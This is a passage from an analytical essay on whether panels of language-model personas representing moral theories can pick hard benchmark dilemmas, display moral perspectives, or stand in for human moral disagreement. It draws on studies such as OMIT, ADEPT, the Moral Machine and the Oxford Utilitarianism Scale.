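Selecting dilemmas by length made no reliable difference, and selecting them by number of harms achieved about a third of the panel's gain. But these are weak baselines, and there is little reason to expect word count to track moral difficulty. A stronger baseline would be to have GPT-4.1-mini answer both frames several times without a persona, then keep the dilemmas on which its answers varied.

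### Why close calls would produce this result

The panel may work simply because it finds close calls, and a small extension of the model of yes/no answers from the previous section shows how. Suppose that each dilemma has a lean *c* that most language models share, positive if they favour the outcome of intervening and negative if they favour the other. The personas push the panel model away from *c*, some by as much as *d* in one direction and some by as much as *d* in the other. If the panel model has a pull *m* towards "no", the dilemma passes the filter when one persona ends up above *m* and another below −*m*:

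*c* + *d* > *m* and *c* − *d* < −*m*, which is the same as |*c*| < *d* − *m*.

A tested model with no persona and its own pull *m*′ answers (N,N) when |*c*| < *m*′. This condition and the filter's are both easiest to meet when *c* is near zero, so the filter will tend to keep the dilemmas on which tested models answer (N,N).

Two of Huang's findings fit this account. On 20 established dilemmas, models broadly agreed about which way each case leans, so something like a shared *c* seems to exist. The bias appeared mainly when a model was nearly undecided, while a model with a firm view gave matching verdicts however Huang phrased the question.

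This isn't a problem for anyone who wants only hard questions, because they are looking for close calls. But it does weaken the connection to moral philosophy, because on this account the theories only push the personas toward opposing answers, and personas built on something else might disagree just as usefully.

The account also gives context for the objection that "no" is always the passive answer in OMIT. Models lean towards "no" on non-moral questions too. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models questions about legal texts in several forms. In English, turning a neutral choice such as "valid or void" into a yes/no question made all five answer "no" more often. When Braun asked whether they disagreed, so that "no" meant agreement, four of the five still gave more negative answers than in the neutral version.

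However, the selected and rejected dilemmas use the same yes/no format, so a constant bias towards "no" cannot alone explain why OBR is higher on the selected ones. The tested models must also have leaned less strongly towards either option on those dilemmas. A strong bias towards "no" in one setting also does not predict a high OBR. GPT-4o gave 70 percent more negative answers in Braun's yes/no version than in the neutral one, yet it has the lowest OBR of the 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an extreme bias towards "no" in Huang's test but answered no in both frames on only 18 percent of OMIT's dilemmas.

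### When "strong disagreement" requires an inconsistent persona

Lee and colleagues also report that mean OBR rose with each level of disagreement among the five personas. They sorted dilemmas by the number of different response pairs the personas gave, calling one pair no disagreement, two partial disagreement and three strong disagreement. They take the increase as evidence of construct validity, since it suggests that the panel's labels track the bias OMIT is designed to measure.

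The scale is flawed because only two of the four response pairs are frame-consistent, so a dilemma with three different pairs must include at least one persona that answered (N,N) or (Y,Y). If three personas favour putting down the deer in both frames and two favour leaving it alone in both, the dilemma gets the maximum of six conflict labels but counts as partial disagreement, because only two response pairs occur. If one persona answers (Y,N), one answers (N,Y) and the other three answer (N,N), the dilemma gets one conflict label but counts as strong disagreement. Lee and colleagues' example of a dilemma with no philosophical conflict, which their filter discards, also has three response pairs and would count as strong disagreement.

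All five personas run on GPT-4.1-mini, so an inconsistent persona is one language model changing its preferred outcome with the frame. OBR measures how often other language models do the same in one direction. The rising trend may show mostly that other models also tend to be inconsistent on the dilemmas where GPT-4.1-mini is. If the inconsistent personas answered (N,N), the argument is almost circular, because Lee and colleagues would be using one model's omission bias to predict another's.

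This objection applies less to the comparison between selected and rejected dilemmas. Apart from the 256 unanimous dilemmas, the panel rejected 183, each of which must include an inconsistent persona. If all five personas had been consistent but not unanimous, some would have answered (Y,N) and others (N,Y), and the dilemma would have passed. So if one inconsistent persona were enough to predict high OBR, these 183 dilemmas should have rates about as high as the selected ones.

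Lee and colleagues do not give a separate OBR for the 183, but their averages imply a rough ceiling. If the tested models never answered (N,N) on a unanimous dilemma, the 183 would account for all of the rejected set's mean OBR of 0.12, and their own OBR would be 0.12 × 439 / 183, or about 0.29. For the five further models, the same calculation gives 0.057 × 439 / 183, or about 0.14. The selected dilemmas scored higher, at 0.30 and 0.166. Any (N,N) answers on the unanimous dilemmas would lower both ceilings. The ceilings are approximate because the averages come from random draws, but they suggest that opposed personas add something beyond the presence of an inconsistent one. Another possible explanation is that the selected dilemmas have more inconsistent personas each.

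### A re-analysis that would separate the explanations

The personas' published response pairs on the selected dilemmas can take the question further. The number of conflict labels on a dilemma almost reveals how many of its personas were inconsistent:

| Inconsistent personas | Consistent personas | Possible number of conflict labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 or 6 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 or 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
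| 3 | 2 | 1 |

If conflict between theories brings out omission bias, OBR should therefore be highest on the dilemmas with the most labels, whereas if the panel model's inconsistency predicts the bias, it should be highest on those with only one or two. At least 39 of the 218 dilemmas must include an inconsistent persona, and probably many more do. The dilemmas have 756 labels in total, and a dilemma with five consistent personas has at least four, so at most 179 can be of that kind.

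A researcher could rerun the tested models on the 436 published prompts and group the results by number of inconsistent personas. The most informative group would be the dilemmas on which all five personas were consistent. If mean OBR in that group stayed near 0.30, the objection would fail for the selected set. If it fell to around 0.12, the level of the rejected dilemmas, the theories would have contributed very little. Separating dilemmas where a persona answered (N,N) from those where one answered (Y,Y) would also help. A shared tendency to answer "no" should raise OBR mainly in the (N,N) group, whereas general difficulty could raise OBR and ABR in both.

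The published records are not enough to determine what caused the original trend, because it also depends on the 439 rejected dilemmas. At Lee and colleagues' prices, rebuilding the whole pool and rerunning the panel would cost about $23, although GPT-5 would not write exactly the same frames again. A researcher could then compare selected and rejected dilemmas with the same number of inconsistent personas to see whether the selected ones still produced more omission bias.

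If the objection were right, the panel would still work as a filter. The gap between selected and rejected dilemmas appeared in all 13 models, including models from companies other than the one that made the panel model, and it does not depend on why the filter works. But the graded trend would no longer support Lee and colleagues' conflict labels, and they would lose their reason for preferring five moral theories to a search that takes less compute and looks for dilemmas on which one small model contradicts itself.

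## The case for panels as a display of moral perspectives

The second argument for panels is that what the personas write is worth reading. A search for dilemmas on which one small model contradicts itself might find hard questions, but it would not produce writing of this kind. A hospital committee that has to share out scarce equipment could use a panel to list what a Kantian, a utilitarian and a care ethicist would each object to, and anyone could check the record later. OMIT makes little use of the personas' writing, since its labels depend only on their yes/no answers.

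### Thirty-two ventilators and two panels

*Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025) presents ADEPT, a program in which personas debate a case and then vote on it. In the test case, an invented English health authority has 32 ventilators and expects 58 patients to need one within three days. The personas choose among four rules for allocating the ventilators.

| Rule | Votes in debate 1 | Votes in debate 2 |
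|---|---|---|
| 1. Best chance of survival first, reassessed every 48 hours; a patient who worsens can lose the machine to someone else | Nurse, consequentialist | None |
| 2. Best chance first; a lottery settles a tie for the last machine, with an extra ticket for front-line health staff and people from the most deprived areas | Disability-rights advocate, virtue ethicist, Catholic bioethicist, care ethicist | Disability-rights advocate, nurse, consequentialist, legal arbiter |
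| 3. Best chance first; no patient loses a machine to another | None | Virtue ethicist, deontologist |
| 4. As rule 1, with an extra point for essential workers | None | None |

Three of the six members on each panel were ethical-theory personas, and the others spoke for a profession, a group or a church. For the second debate, Zohny replaced the Catholic bioethicist and the care ethicist with a Kantian deontologist and a legal arbiter. A text file for each persona lists its principle, the questions it typically asks, its style of argument and its "forbidden moves". The deontologist, for instance, may not treat consequences as decisive. All the personas ran on OpenAI's o3. They made opening statements, replied to each other and cast secret ballots, and ADEPT saved every prompt, speech and vote.

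In the first debate, the majority objected to taking a ventilator away from a patient for someone else's benefit. The Catholic bioethicist argued that this would make the patient's death a means of freeing the machine. The care ethicist described families and clinicians dreading each reassessment, and the disability-rights advocate said that the scores used to predict survival underestimate disabled people's chances. The consequentialist answered that rule 1 would save six to nine more lives than a fixed allocation.

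The second debate was more about law and duty. The legal arbiter argued that taking a ventilator from one patient to give to another could breach the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The nurse dropped rule 1, and so did the consequentialist, after counting lawsuits, staff trauma and lost public trust as harms. The deontologist rejected rule 2 as well, arguing that the extra lottery tickets denied patients equal respect. The virtue ethicist also moved to rule 3, arguing that connecting a ventilator creates a covenant with the patient and family.

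Rule 2 won by four votes to two both times, but the second panel unanimously opposed withdrawal, which had divided the first. Rule 2 does not mention withdrawal, but the personas took it to forbid withdrawal. On that reading, rules 2 and 3 give the machines to the same people unless there is a tie for the last machine. A committee would learn of the panel's agreement from the speeches and not from the result, which is a good reason to keep the speeches.

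### What two debates can establish

Zohny reports that the new members changed the final positions of all four continuing personas, but the vote tables show that only three changed. The disability-rights advocate chose rule 2 both times. The cause of the changes is also hard to identify, because two seats changed at once and Zohny ran each debate only once, at a temperature of 0.7. The same six personas might have voted differently on a second run. In the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics*, Zohny links the nurse's switch to the legal arbiter's warnings. This reading of the transcript is plausible, but the design cannot separate the arbiter's influence from the deontologist's, or either from chance. A fair test would be to run each panel 20 times, along with panels that differ by a single seat. A ballot before the discussion would also show which personas changed their positions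 during it.

Anyone can reread the speeches in a debate's saved record, but running the debate again will produce different ones.

Inspecting the logs does reveal problems. Zohny describes the factual inputs as constant, and the scenario was the same in both debates, but the consequentialist persona added its own estimates. In the first debate it estimated that rule 1 would save six to nine more lives. In the second it estimated that rule 2 would reduce the number of direct survivors by less than 2 percent, which is about one person even if all 58 patients lived. The two estimates might cover different periods, but the persona gave no data for either. Zohny calls the consequentialist's revised reasoning "adaptively convenient" and also found that the care ethicist had cited studies inaccurately. A reader can catch such errors in the log but can't tell from it why the model made them.

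The agreement between the panels is also ambiguous. Zohny allows that o3 may tend to choose options that look fair and uncontroversial, whatever persona it is given. Asking o3 to vote a few dozen times without a persona would have been an easy way to check this.

Two debates can show that a panel can produce distinct, readable arguments about a realistic policy and that its votes can differ between runs with different members, but they cannot show how often changing the members changes the votes.

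### Ten framings without a discussion

Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Pull or Not to Pull?*, tested far more cases and left out the debate. They gave 14 models 27 dilemmas from *Absurd Trolley Problems*, a public collection of cases, some classic and others involving lobsters or the Mona Lisa. Each model answered every dilemma under ten system prompts. Nine assigned it the role of an ethics expert guided by a particular outlook, and the tenth named no outlook. Each prompt produced 378 answers (14 × 27), in which "yes" meant pulling the lever. Ding and colleagues also checked whether each explanation contradicted its answer.

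| Framing | Answered yes | Explanation contradicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 82% | 5% |
| Virtue ethics | 80% | 5% |
| Altruism | 76% | 6% |
| Fairness and equality | 67% | 6% |
| No outlook named | 66% | 8% |
| Deontology | 63% | 14% |
| Egoism | 61% | 8% |
| Safety first | 44% | 7% |
| Lawfulness | 37% | 7% |
| Family loyalty | 31% | 9% |

These averages imply that at least 51 percent of the answers differ between the utilitarian and family-loyalty framings, and at least 19 percent between the utilitarian and deontological ones. The real figures are probably higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average. For the same reason, the three-point gap between deontology and the unframed prompt could mean that the models hardly responded to the word "deontology", or that they changed many answers in both directions.

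The experiment tests how far a model's verdicts follow an instruction, and they clearly do for at least some outlooks. It does not test whether the model has a moral view of its own, or whether people who hold the named outlook would answer the same way. The yes rate doesn't measure utilitarianism either, because pulling the lever does not always produce the better outcome in these dilemmas.

Under the deontology framing, about 53 of the 378 explanations contradicted the answers they accompanied. Ding and colleagues trace this to cases where a model stated a rule against harming innocents and then decided by the consequences. These contradictions matter more for displaying moral perspectives than for selecting test questions, because a committee would read the explanations for the reasons, while someone selecting questions can ignore them.

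Their figures for single dilemmas need care, because the text and charts are sometimes inconsistent. The main text reports that no models accepted a bribe outside the egoism and family-loyalty framings, but an appendix gives an acceptance rate of 41 percent for utilitarianism. The results also date from mid-2025, cover models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and rest on one wording of each dilemma. Wording can greatly affect the answers. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, which had seemed to avoid the utilitarian answer to a trolley problem, gave it 99 to 100 percent of the time once the prompt was reworded.

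### When the models talk to each other

ADEPT's personas heard each other before voting, and discussion can change a model's verdict even without personas. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, had six models rate from 1 to 7 how acceptable it was to break a moral rule for the greater good. Each model first answered alone. Two or three copies of it then discussed the dilemma for up to six rounds, trying to reach a shared judgment, before each gave a final rating in private.

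The groups were more willing to break the rule in personal dilemmas, where someone must do direct harm, such as pushing one person to save five. Discussion raised the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by roughly 80 percent (an estimated log-odds effect of 0.594). It had no significant effect in impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch. All six models showed the shift in personal dilemmas, although GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three.

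Human groups shift the same way, apparently because they become more sensitive to consequences. Keshmirian and colleagues found no single explanation that held across the models. GPT-4.1 groups became more willing to break a rule when the gain was large, while Llama 3.3 groups also came to favour some choices with the worst outcomes more. These groups shifted without a utilitarian member, so a more utilitarian verdict after a discussion is poor evidence that the utilitarian had the best arguments.

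How readily each persona gives way is another influence. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) used 131 relationship disputes from Reddit that had evenly divided human annotators. Each of its 500 personas combined an age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality, rather than following a moral theory. The personas rated who was more to blame, from 1 for the narrator to 5 for the other side. Ideology and personality affected these first ratings most. Libertarian-left personas blamed the narrator least and authoritarian-right personas most. On three of the four models, though, every group of personas leaned towards blaming the narrator, so the personas changed the strength of the model's leaning but not its direction.

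Liu and colleagues then paired personas that disagreed and let them argue for up to five rounds. Pairs with open or agreeable personalities reached agreement more often, while authoritarian personas took longer and agreed less. The models also became more confident in their ratings, whether or not they had changed them. If a persona's temperament affects who gives way, a debate between a Kantian and a utilitarian may depend partly on the manners the designer gave them, and ADEPT's persona files include a field for manners.

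These experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, but other group members also influence newer models. *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max, in groups of four copies. One copy judged a dilemma, read arguments from the other three, whose positions the researchers had assigned, and judged again. The more capable models resisted a majority but gave in when all three opposed them, and one became firmer in its view when it had a single ally. This is a better-controlled test of Zohny's claim that membership matters, because the researchers varied the number of supporters directly. The same effect might explain why ADEPT's virtue ethicist voted for rule 3 only when the deontologist was there to argue for it.

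A debate can even end outside the range of its members' starting views. In the standard mathematical models of opinion, each person moves towards a weighted average of the others' views, so a group that starts between 3 and 5 on a scale has to finish between 3 and 5. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that some families of language models finish outside their starting range.

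When each persona answers alone, as in OMIT, the differences show how the instructions change one model's verdict. After a debate, the verdicts also reflect who else spoke, how many of them agreed and how easily each persona yields. A designer who wants to display a range of views should record them before any discussion, because discussion may narrow the range. Debate makes more sense when the aim is a compromise. Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler propose a "moral parliament" of AI delegates for deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics, in which each delegate has a reason to put forward motions the others can accept.

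### Role-play and representation

No nurse, lawyer or disabled person took part in ADEPT's debates. The nurse persona's file nevertheless includes an instruction for o3 to draw on "lived bedside experience", and the output reads as though o3 had some. Critics of such panels can fairly object that a committee might mistake fluent role-play for representation, and feel it had heard from nurses when it had only read a model's prediction of what nurses think. This risk is greater for these personas than for the ethical-theory ones, because anyone can check the deontologist's speech against Kant's books, while checking the nurse's requires asking nurses.

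Making personas more useful can also make them less accurate representations of their theories. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), which describes a system for group ethics classes, reports that in pilot sessions a bare instruction to adopt a deontological perspective often produced vague or complicated answers. The system's deontologist became Hoon Park, a philosophy student with a background in political science who often stresses worst cases. Students may well find Hoon Park easier to argue with, but Kant's theory doesn't require a focus on worst cases, and a student could easily mistake the character's habits for part of the theory.

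Zohny accepts much of this. He asks who decides whether a persona is representative, suggests that experts review the personas, and describes ADEPT as a laboratory for moral reasoning, not an oracle. Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026) go further in the design of *KITA AI*, a more recent system. They give each persona a demographic identity and a value system, have the personas debate a policy, and report continuing disagreement as a result instead of forcing a vote. They also warn that the system's output "should not be regarded as consultations with the population".

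The reply works for arguments but not for votes. If the disability-rights persona points out that a survival score may be biased, the committee can look into the score regardless of who raised the point. But the four-to-two result in each ADEPT debate depends on which six personas Zohny chose, so calling the four a majority is misleading.

A display may also not be neutral in its effect on readers. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) reports that a model programmed with deontology made people more deontological, which in turn made them more negative about every social and political policy in the study. A utilitarian model also shifted people's moral leanings, but that shift had no significant effect on their policy views. A panel that gives both theories equal space could therefore still push a committee in one direction.

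Zohny's paper and the KITA AI paper both present their systems as aids to human judgment, but neither tests whether people judge better with them. A trial could give ethics committees equal time to deliberate but show a panel's log to only some of them. Independent experts could then assess whether the committees with the log found relevant considerations that the others missed.

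## The case against treating panel disagreement as human disagreement

A panel can find hard test questions, or list arguments for a committee, without resembling any group of people. But anyone who uses its splits to learn which questions divide the public assumes that it resembles the public in at least that respect. Lee and colleagues do not claim this for OMIT, but it is easy to assume because a panel costs a few dollars and a good survey costs thousands. The objections come from moral psychology and philosophy and do not depend on evidence about language models, so they would apply even if five ethics professors replaced the personas and each argued for one theory without error.

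### Two halves of a utilitarian

Most people do not settle moral questions by applying a theory. In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) see little reason to think that ordinary people use explicit theories at all, let alone the ones academics debate. A person's judgments can still resemble a theory in some respects, and Kahane and colleagues built the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale to measure how closely people resemble utilitarians. Respondents rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

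Four of the statements concern instrumental harm, which means harming some people to help more people. One is that you may torture an innocent person to get information that would stop a bomb from killing hundreds. The other five concern impartial beneficence, the idea that everyone's well-being matters equally, even when acting on it requires a large personal sacrifice. One is that we should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone whose kidneys have failed.

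Bentham's theory requires both attitudes, but ordinary people who have one often lack the other. Kahane and colleagues recruited 960 people online and found a correlation of 0.04 between the two sets of answers, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.14 in a second sample of 282 people, and 0.75 among 81 graduate students and academics in moral philosophy. The philosophers' correlation was higher perhaps because studying the theory connects the two attitudes, or because philosophy attracts people who already connect them.

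When Kahane and colleagues divided the 282 people at the midpoint of each subscale, 118 were low on both, 50 were high on both and 114 were high on only one. So most people who accepted either half of utilitarianism accepted only one. In a French version of the scale, according to *The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale*, the average answer was 4.10 for impartial beneficence, above the midpoint, and 3.19 for instrumental harm, below it. Acceptance of instrumental harm rose with psychopathic traits, and impartial beneficence rose with empathy and religiosity, so people with different personalities could look utilitarian on different questions.

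People are not consistent even within the half that concerns breaking rules. Kahane and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who would sacrifice one life to save several were no more willing than others to approve of lying for the greater good. This matters for OMIT because it uses one utilitarian persona to answer dilemmas drawn from ten separate rules, including rules against killing and deceiving.

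The utilitarian persona counts everyone impartially and is not allowed to treat duties as primary reasons, so it combines attitudes that most people don't hold together. Only 4 to 5 percent of the two online samples averaged 5 or more on the whole scale. No other persona shared the utilitarian's verdict on at least 57 of OMIT's 218 dilemmas, so more than a quarter of the benchmark counts as contested because of an outlook that very few people hold. The public might still be divided on those 57, since people can reach a utilitarian's verdict for other reasons, but the panel's disagreement is not evidence that they do.

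### Five equal votes

Philosophers do not divide into five equal camps either. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 1,785 philosophers from around the world, 23 percent of those invited, answered at least 50 questions about their views. Their answers on normative ethics, the study of what makes acts right or wrong, were as follows.

| View | Accept or lean towards it | Endorse it and no other listed view |
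|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| Deontology | 32.1% | 19.7% |
| Consequentialism | 30.6% | 21.4% |
| Other | 18.2% | |

The first column adds up to more than 100 percent because about 15 percent of respondents endorsed a combination. Others wrote in pluralism or particularism (the view that morality does not rest on general principles). The question did not offer care ethics or contractualism, so the survey has no figures for two of the five theories on OMIT's panel.

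Weighting the personas by these percentages would not make their votes equivalent to a poll of philosophers, because a philosopher's theory poorly predicts their verdicts. In the same survey, 532 respondents endorsed consequentialism but 1,101 favoured diverting the runaway trolley, so at least 569 reached the verdict most associated with consequentialism without endorsing the theory. Only 382 favoured pushing a man off a footbridge to save five people from the trolley, so at least 150 of the consequentialists did not favour pushing him.

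The survey also covers a narrow range of philosophy. Four in five respondents placed themselves in the analytic tradition, which dominates English-speaking departments, and more than half worked in the United States. The organisers left out questions from non-Western traditions because they could not find any that enough respondents would know.

Kahane and colleagues gave their 81 experts a wider choice, which included religious ethics, common-sense morality and non-Western views. OMIT's panel includes none of these, and each could change the argument about the debt to your relative. For a Confucian, what you owe people depends on your role in their lives, so it matters a great deal whether the relative is a distant cousin or the uncle who brought you up. A Muslim might cite the Qur'an's instruction to lenders to give a struggling debtor more time, in which case you would still owe the money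 but repayment would no longer be urgent.

The British philosopher W. D. Ross held that we have several basic duties, such as keeping promises, returning kindness and helping others, and that none of them always outranks the rest. A Rossian would weigh the promise, your poverty and the family tie, and judge which matters most in this case. Many people would probably talk about the debt in much the same way. OMIT's prompts nearly rule out this kind of weighing, since each persona must set aside most of what the other theories value. Adding a Rossian, a Confucian and a rabbi to the panel would widen the range of arguments, but their votes still wouldn't show how many people agree with each of them.

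### Facts, interests and cultures

People who share every moral principle can still disagree about what to do. In *Parfit's 'Triple Theory' and its Troubles*, McNaughton and Rawling (2014) distinguish two mistakes. You might think it is warm outside when it is cold, or you might know it is cold but fail to see that as a reason to wear a coat. OMIT's frames leave little room for disagreement about the facts because they state what will happen after each answer. A real passenger in the car might doubt that the friend knows how to kill a deer painlessly, or think that a vet could save it.

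Holding the facts constant makes sense if a researcher wants to isolate differences in values, but it also removes much of what people argue about in public. The two sides of a dispute over vaccination or nuclear power, for example, usually expect different things to happen.

People's moral judgments also depend on their interests and relationships. Kahane and colleagues cite studies in which people approved more readily of sacrificing someone when they stood to gain, and in which they favoured compatriots over foreigners and relatives over strangers. People also differ in how much closeness matters to them. Those who identify with all of humanity make less of a moral distinction between close and distant people, according to *People Who Identify with All of Humanity*. A persona has no interests or relationships of its own. The care ethicist can give weight to a family tie, but the panel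 model chooses that single weight, whereas a population would have thousands of different ones.

The best-known evidence on culture comes from the Moral Machine, a website on which visitors decide whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of lives at stake, the ages of the people and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Worldwide, the strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones, so roughly three in four decisions between the two favoured the young.

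Awad and colleagues then grouped the 130 countries that had at least 100 respondents by their pattern of preferences, and found three clusters that broadly matched geography and culture. One contains North America and many European countries, and another contains Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The differences between clusters correlated with countries' institutions and with long-standing cultural traits. None of OMIT's five prompts mentions a country, so the panel returns the same split whichever country a researcher is studying.

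The same experiment supports the sceptic's case less strongly for differences within a population. Almost half a million visitors also reported their age, gender, income, education, politics and religion, and none of these reversed the direction of any of the nine preferences. Men and women, for example, both favoured sparing women, and women did so more strongly. But these preferences are averages. A quarter of individual decisions about age still went against the average preference, and a panel would have to track such individual differences.

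### When the theories agree and people do not

A panel could also miss human disagreement because its theories agree. Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that the best versions of Kantianism, contractualism and one form of consequentialism condemn the same acts. He called the combined view the Triple Theory, and compared supporters of the three traditions to people climbing the same mountain from different sides.

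Parfit's lectures *What We Could Rationally Will* (2002) give an early version of the argument. They start from a principle he finds in Kant, that it is wrong to treat people in ways to which they could not rationally consent. Suppose that you and a stranger are trapped after an earthquake, and rescuers can save either the stranger's life or your leg. Parfit thinks you could rationally choose to save your leg, because losing it would be bad for you, or the stranger's life, because other people's well-being also gives you reasons. The stranger could not rationally choose to die to save your leg. Saving the stranger is therefore the only act to which you could both rationally consent, and a consequentialist would also recommend it.

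In *On What Matters*, Parfit applies similar reasoning to general rules:

1. A Kantian, on his revised version of the theory, should follow the principles that everyone could rationally choose for everyone to accept.
2. Everyone has strong enough impartial reasons to choose the principles whose general acceptance would make things go best.
3. Somebody would have decisive reasons to refuse any other set.
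4. The Kantian should therefore follow the principles that make things go best, and these are the principles of rule consequentialism.

Parfit argues that they are also the principles that nobody could reasonably reject, which brings in Scanlon.

If Parfit is right, a panel using his versions of the three theories would be unanimous about many dilemmas that still divide the public. Expert rules and popular preferences already differ over self-driving cars. Awad and colleagues point out that an official German commission proposed in 2017 that cars should not choose between people by age, whereas visitors to the Moral Machine strongly preferred to spare the young.

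Critics doubt that Parfit has shown as much agreement as he thinks. Steps 2 and 3 depend on his own views about reasons and rationality, which a Kantian may reject. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, in *On What Matters, Volumes 1 and 2*, concludes that Parfit has matched rule consequentialism with a principle that actual Kantians need not believe, so their disagreement with consequentialists may be as deep as ever. McNaughton and Rawling are blunter, writing "of course they agree if they've been modified to do so". Parfit allows that the three parts may sometimes conflict, according to Times Higher Education's *On What Matters, Volumes I and II*, and takes this as a reason to keep revising them.

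The objection is good, and it supports the view that the traditional theories are rivals, but it does not help anyone who wants to learn about the public from a panel. OMIT's prompts use a fairly traditional Kant, and they use Bentham rather than the rule consequentialism in Parfit's argument. Its Kantian and contractualist personas favoured opposite outcomes on 46 dilemmas. If a designer rewrote those two prompts to follow Parfit, that number might fall close to zero, but public opinion about the dilemmas would not change.

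### Four claims and the evidence for each

Someone who reads a split panel as a sign of disagreement could be making any of four claims. Each claim needs different evidence, and none implies another.

| Claim | Example from the debt dilemma | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The case is contested in ethical theory | Kantians and utilitarians reach opposite answers | Published arguments, or verdicts from philosophers who hold each theory |
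| Reasonable people could differ | A person who repays and a person who refuses could each defend the choice | A sound case for each side that survives criticism |
| A given share of people would say yes | 60 percent of Canadian adults would repay | A representative sample of Canadian adults who answer the same question |
| A given group holds this view | Most Catholics think that you must repay | A representative sample of Catholics, with questions about their reasons |

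OMIT depends only on the first claim, and arguably on less, since its panel only has to find hard test questions. But a persona's verdict supports that claim only if the persona applies its theory competently. A specialist could check this in an afternoon by reading 30 of the retained dilemmas.

Whether reasonable people could differ depends on the quality of the arguments, so counting how many people hold each view can't settle it. Half of a population might hold a view only because of a false rumour, and a minority of 3 percent might have an excellent case. A panel can supply a candidate argument for each side, but a person with relevant knowledge has to decide whether both arguments are any good.

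Estimating what share of people hold a moral view requires a sample of those people. With 100 randomly chosen adults, the margin of error on a percentage is about ten points either way, and with 1,000 it is about three. A large number of answers does not make up for a poor sample. The Moral Machine's millions of decisions came from people who chose to visit the website, so even that data does not show what share of any country's adults would spare the young. Running a five-persona panel a thousand times would be even less useful, because the extra answers would only give a more precise estimate of how the panel model responds.

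To learn what a group believes, a researcher has to ask its members. Kahane and colleagues did this when they checked their scale, and the 19 experts who described themselves as utilitarians scored higher than the 58 who named another view. The makers of a panel could run a similar check by giving its dilemmas to 20 self-described Kantians and comparing their answers with the Kantian persona's. To show that a view is distinctive of a group, they would need to ask outsiders too. Most non-Catholics, for example, may agree with Catholics that you must repay.

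### A proxy that only has to rank

Defenders of panels have a good reply to much of this. Panel disagreement can be a useful proxy even if panels don't work the way people do, as long as it ranks dilemmas roughly by how much they divide people. Suppose a share *h* of a stated group answers yes to a dilemma. The minority's share, the smaller of *h* and 1 − *h*, measures how divided the group is, from 0 when everyone agrees to 0.5 when the group splits evenly. The reply requires only that dilemmas with more panel disagreement tend to have larger minorities.

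Imagined minorities of 5, 20 and 45 percent on three dilemmas show how a panel could rank human disagreement without measuring it. If the panel gave these dilemmas zero, two and six conflict labels, its ranking would be perfect, although the percentages couldn't be calculated from the labels. A researcher who could afford to survey people about only 50 of 657 dilemmas could use such a ranking to choose them.

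There is also some reason to expect panel disagreement to correlate with human disagreement. Kahane and colleagues think it plausible that ethical theories grew out of intuitions that ordinary people share, and that people are drawn to a theory partly because they feel some of those intuitions more strongly than others do. A dilemma that sets a promise against a large benefit could then divide Kantians from utilitarians and also divide people who have never heard of either theory. On this view, panel disagreement could help predict human disagreement even though few people are utilitarians.

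The reply works against objections that apply equally to every dilemma. If the panel exaggerated all disagreement by the same amount, the ranking would not change. But several of the problems above affect some dilemmas more than others. A dilemma that divides people over facts, or over how much they owe their families, may leave the personas unanimous and so rank too low. One on which only the utilitarian persona dissents may rank too high. In OMIT, for example, a dilemma gets four labels when the utilitarian persona opposes four consistent personas, and also when two personas oppose two others and the fifth is inconsistent. A public with few committed utilitarians could easily be far more divided over the second dilemma than the first.

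A ranking could also be right for one country but not another, so a defender has to say which group it describes. Lee and colleagues found that omission bias rises with panel disagreement, which shows that a panel can rank dilemmas by how tested models behave. But models may answer inconsistently on questions that people find easy. To test the reply, researchers would have to compare the panel's ranking with people's answers, including on dilemmas where the personas agreed. A survey limited to the 218 dilemmas that OMIT kept could not reveal disagreement among people that the panel had missed.

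## Do the personas reason by their assigned theories?

Calling a dilemma a conflict between utilitarianism and deontology makes sense only if one persona applied Bentham's theory and the other applied Kant's. Lee and colleagues report no check of this by philosophers. A panel can still pick out useful dilemmas even if its personas misapply their theories.

The ETHICS dataset, from 2020, was an earlier attempt to sort moral questions by theory. Its deontology items test whether a model can follow a rule, its utilitarianism items whether it can tell which of two situations is more pleasant, and its virtue items whether it can identify a character trait. In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, the philosophers Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024) object that followers of all three theories care about rules, pleasure and character, but disagree about which of these explains the others. A rule utilitarian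 keeps promises because people are happier when everyone keeps them, and a Kantian because nobody could will that everyone broke them. A consequentialist can admire honesty for its good results, while a virtue ethicist treats honesty as basic and uses it to explain right action. A model that follows the rule about promises could therefore be applying any of the three theories.

Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin also relabelled 100 random items from each category. They disagreed with the crowdworkers' labels on 19 percent of the utilitarianism pairs and found that a model could answer 18 percent of the deontology items using only facts about what is physically impossible.

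### What the bans leave out

The OMIT prompts avoid part of this criticism. Each states the basic test of its theory, and Lee and colleagues bar the rival considerations only as "primary reasons". A Benthamite persona may still point out that breaking a promise damages trust, as long as it values trust for the sake of happiness. On this reading, the utilitarian prompt is close to what Bentham thought.

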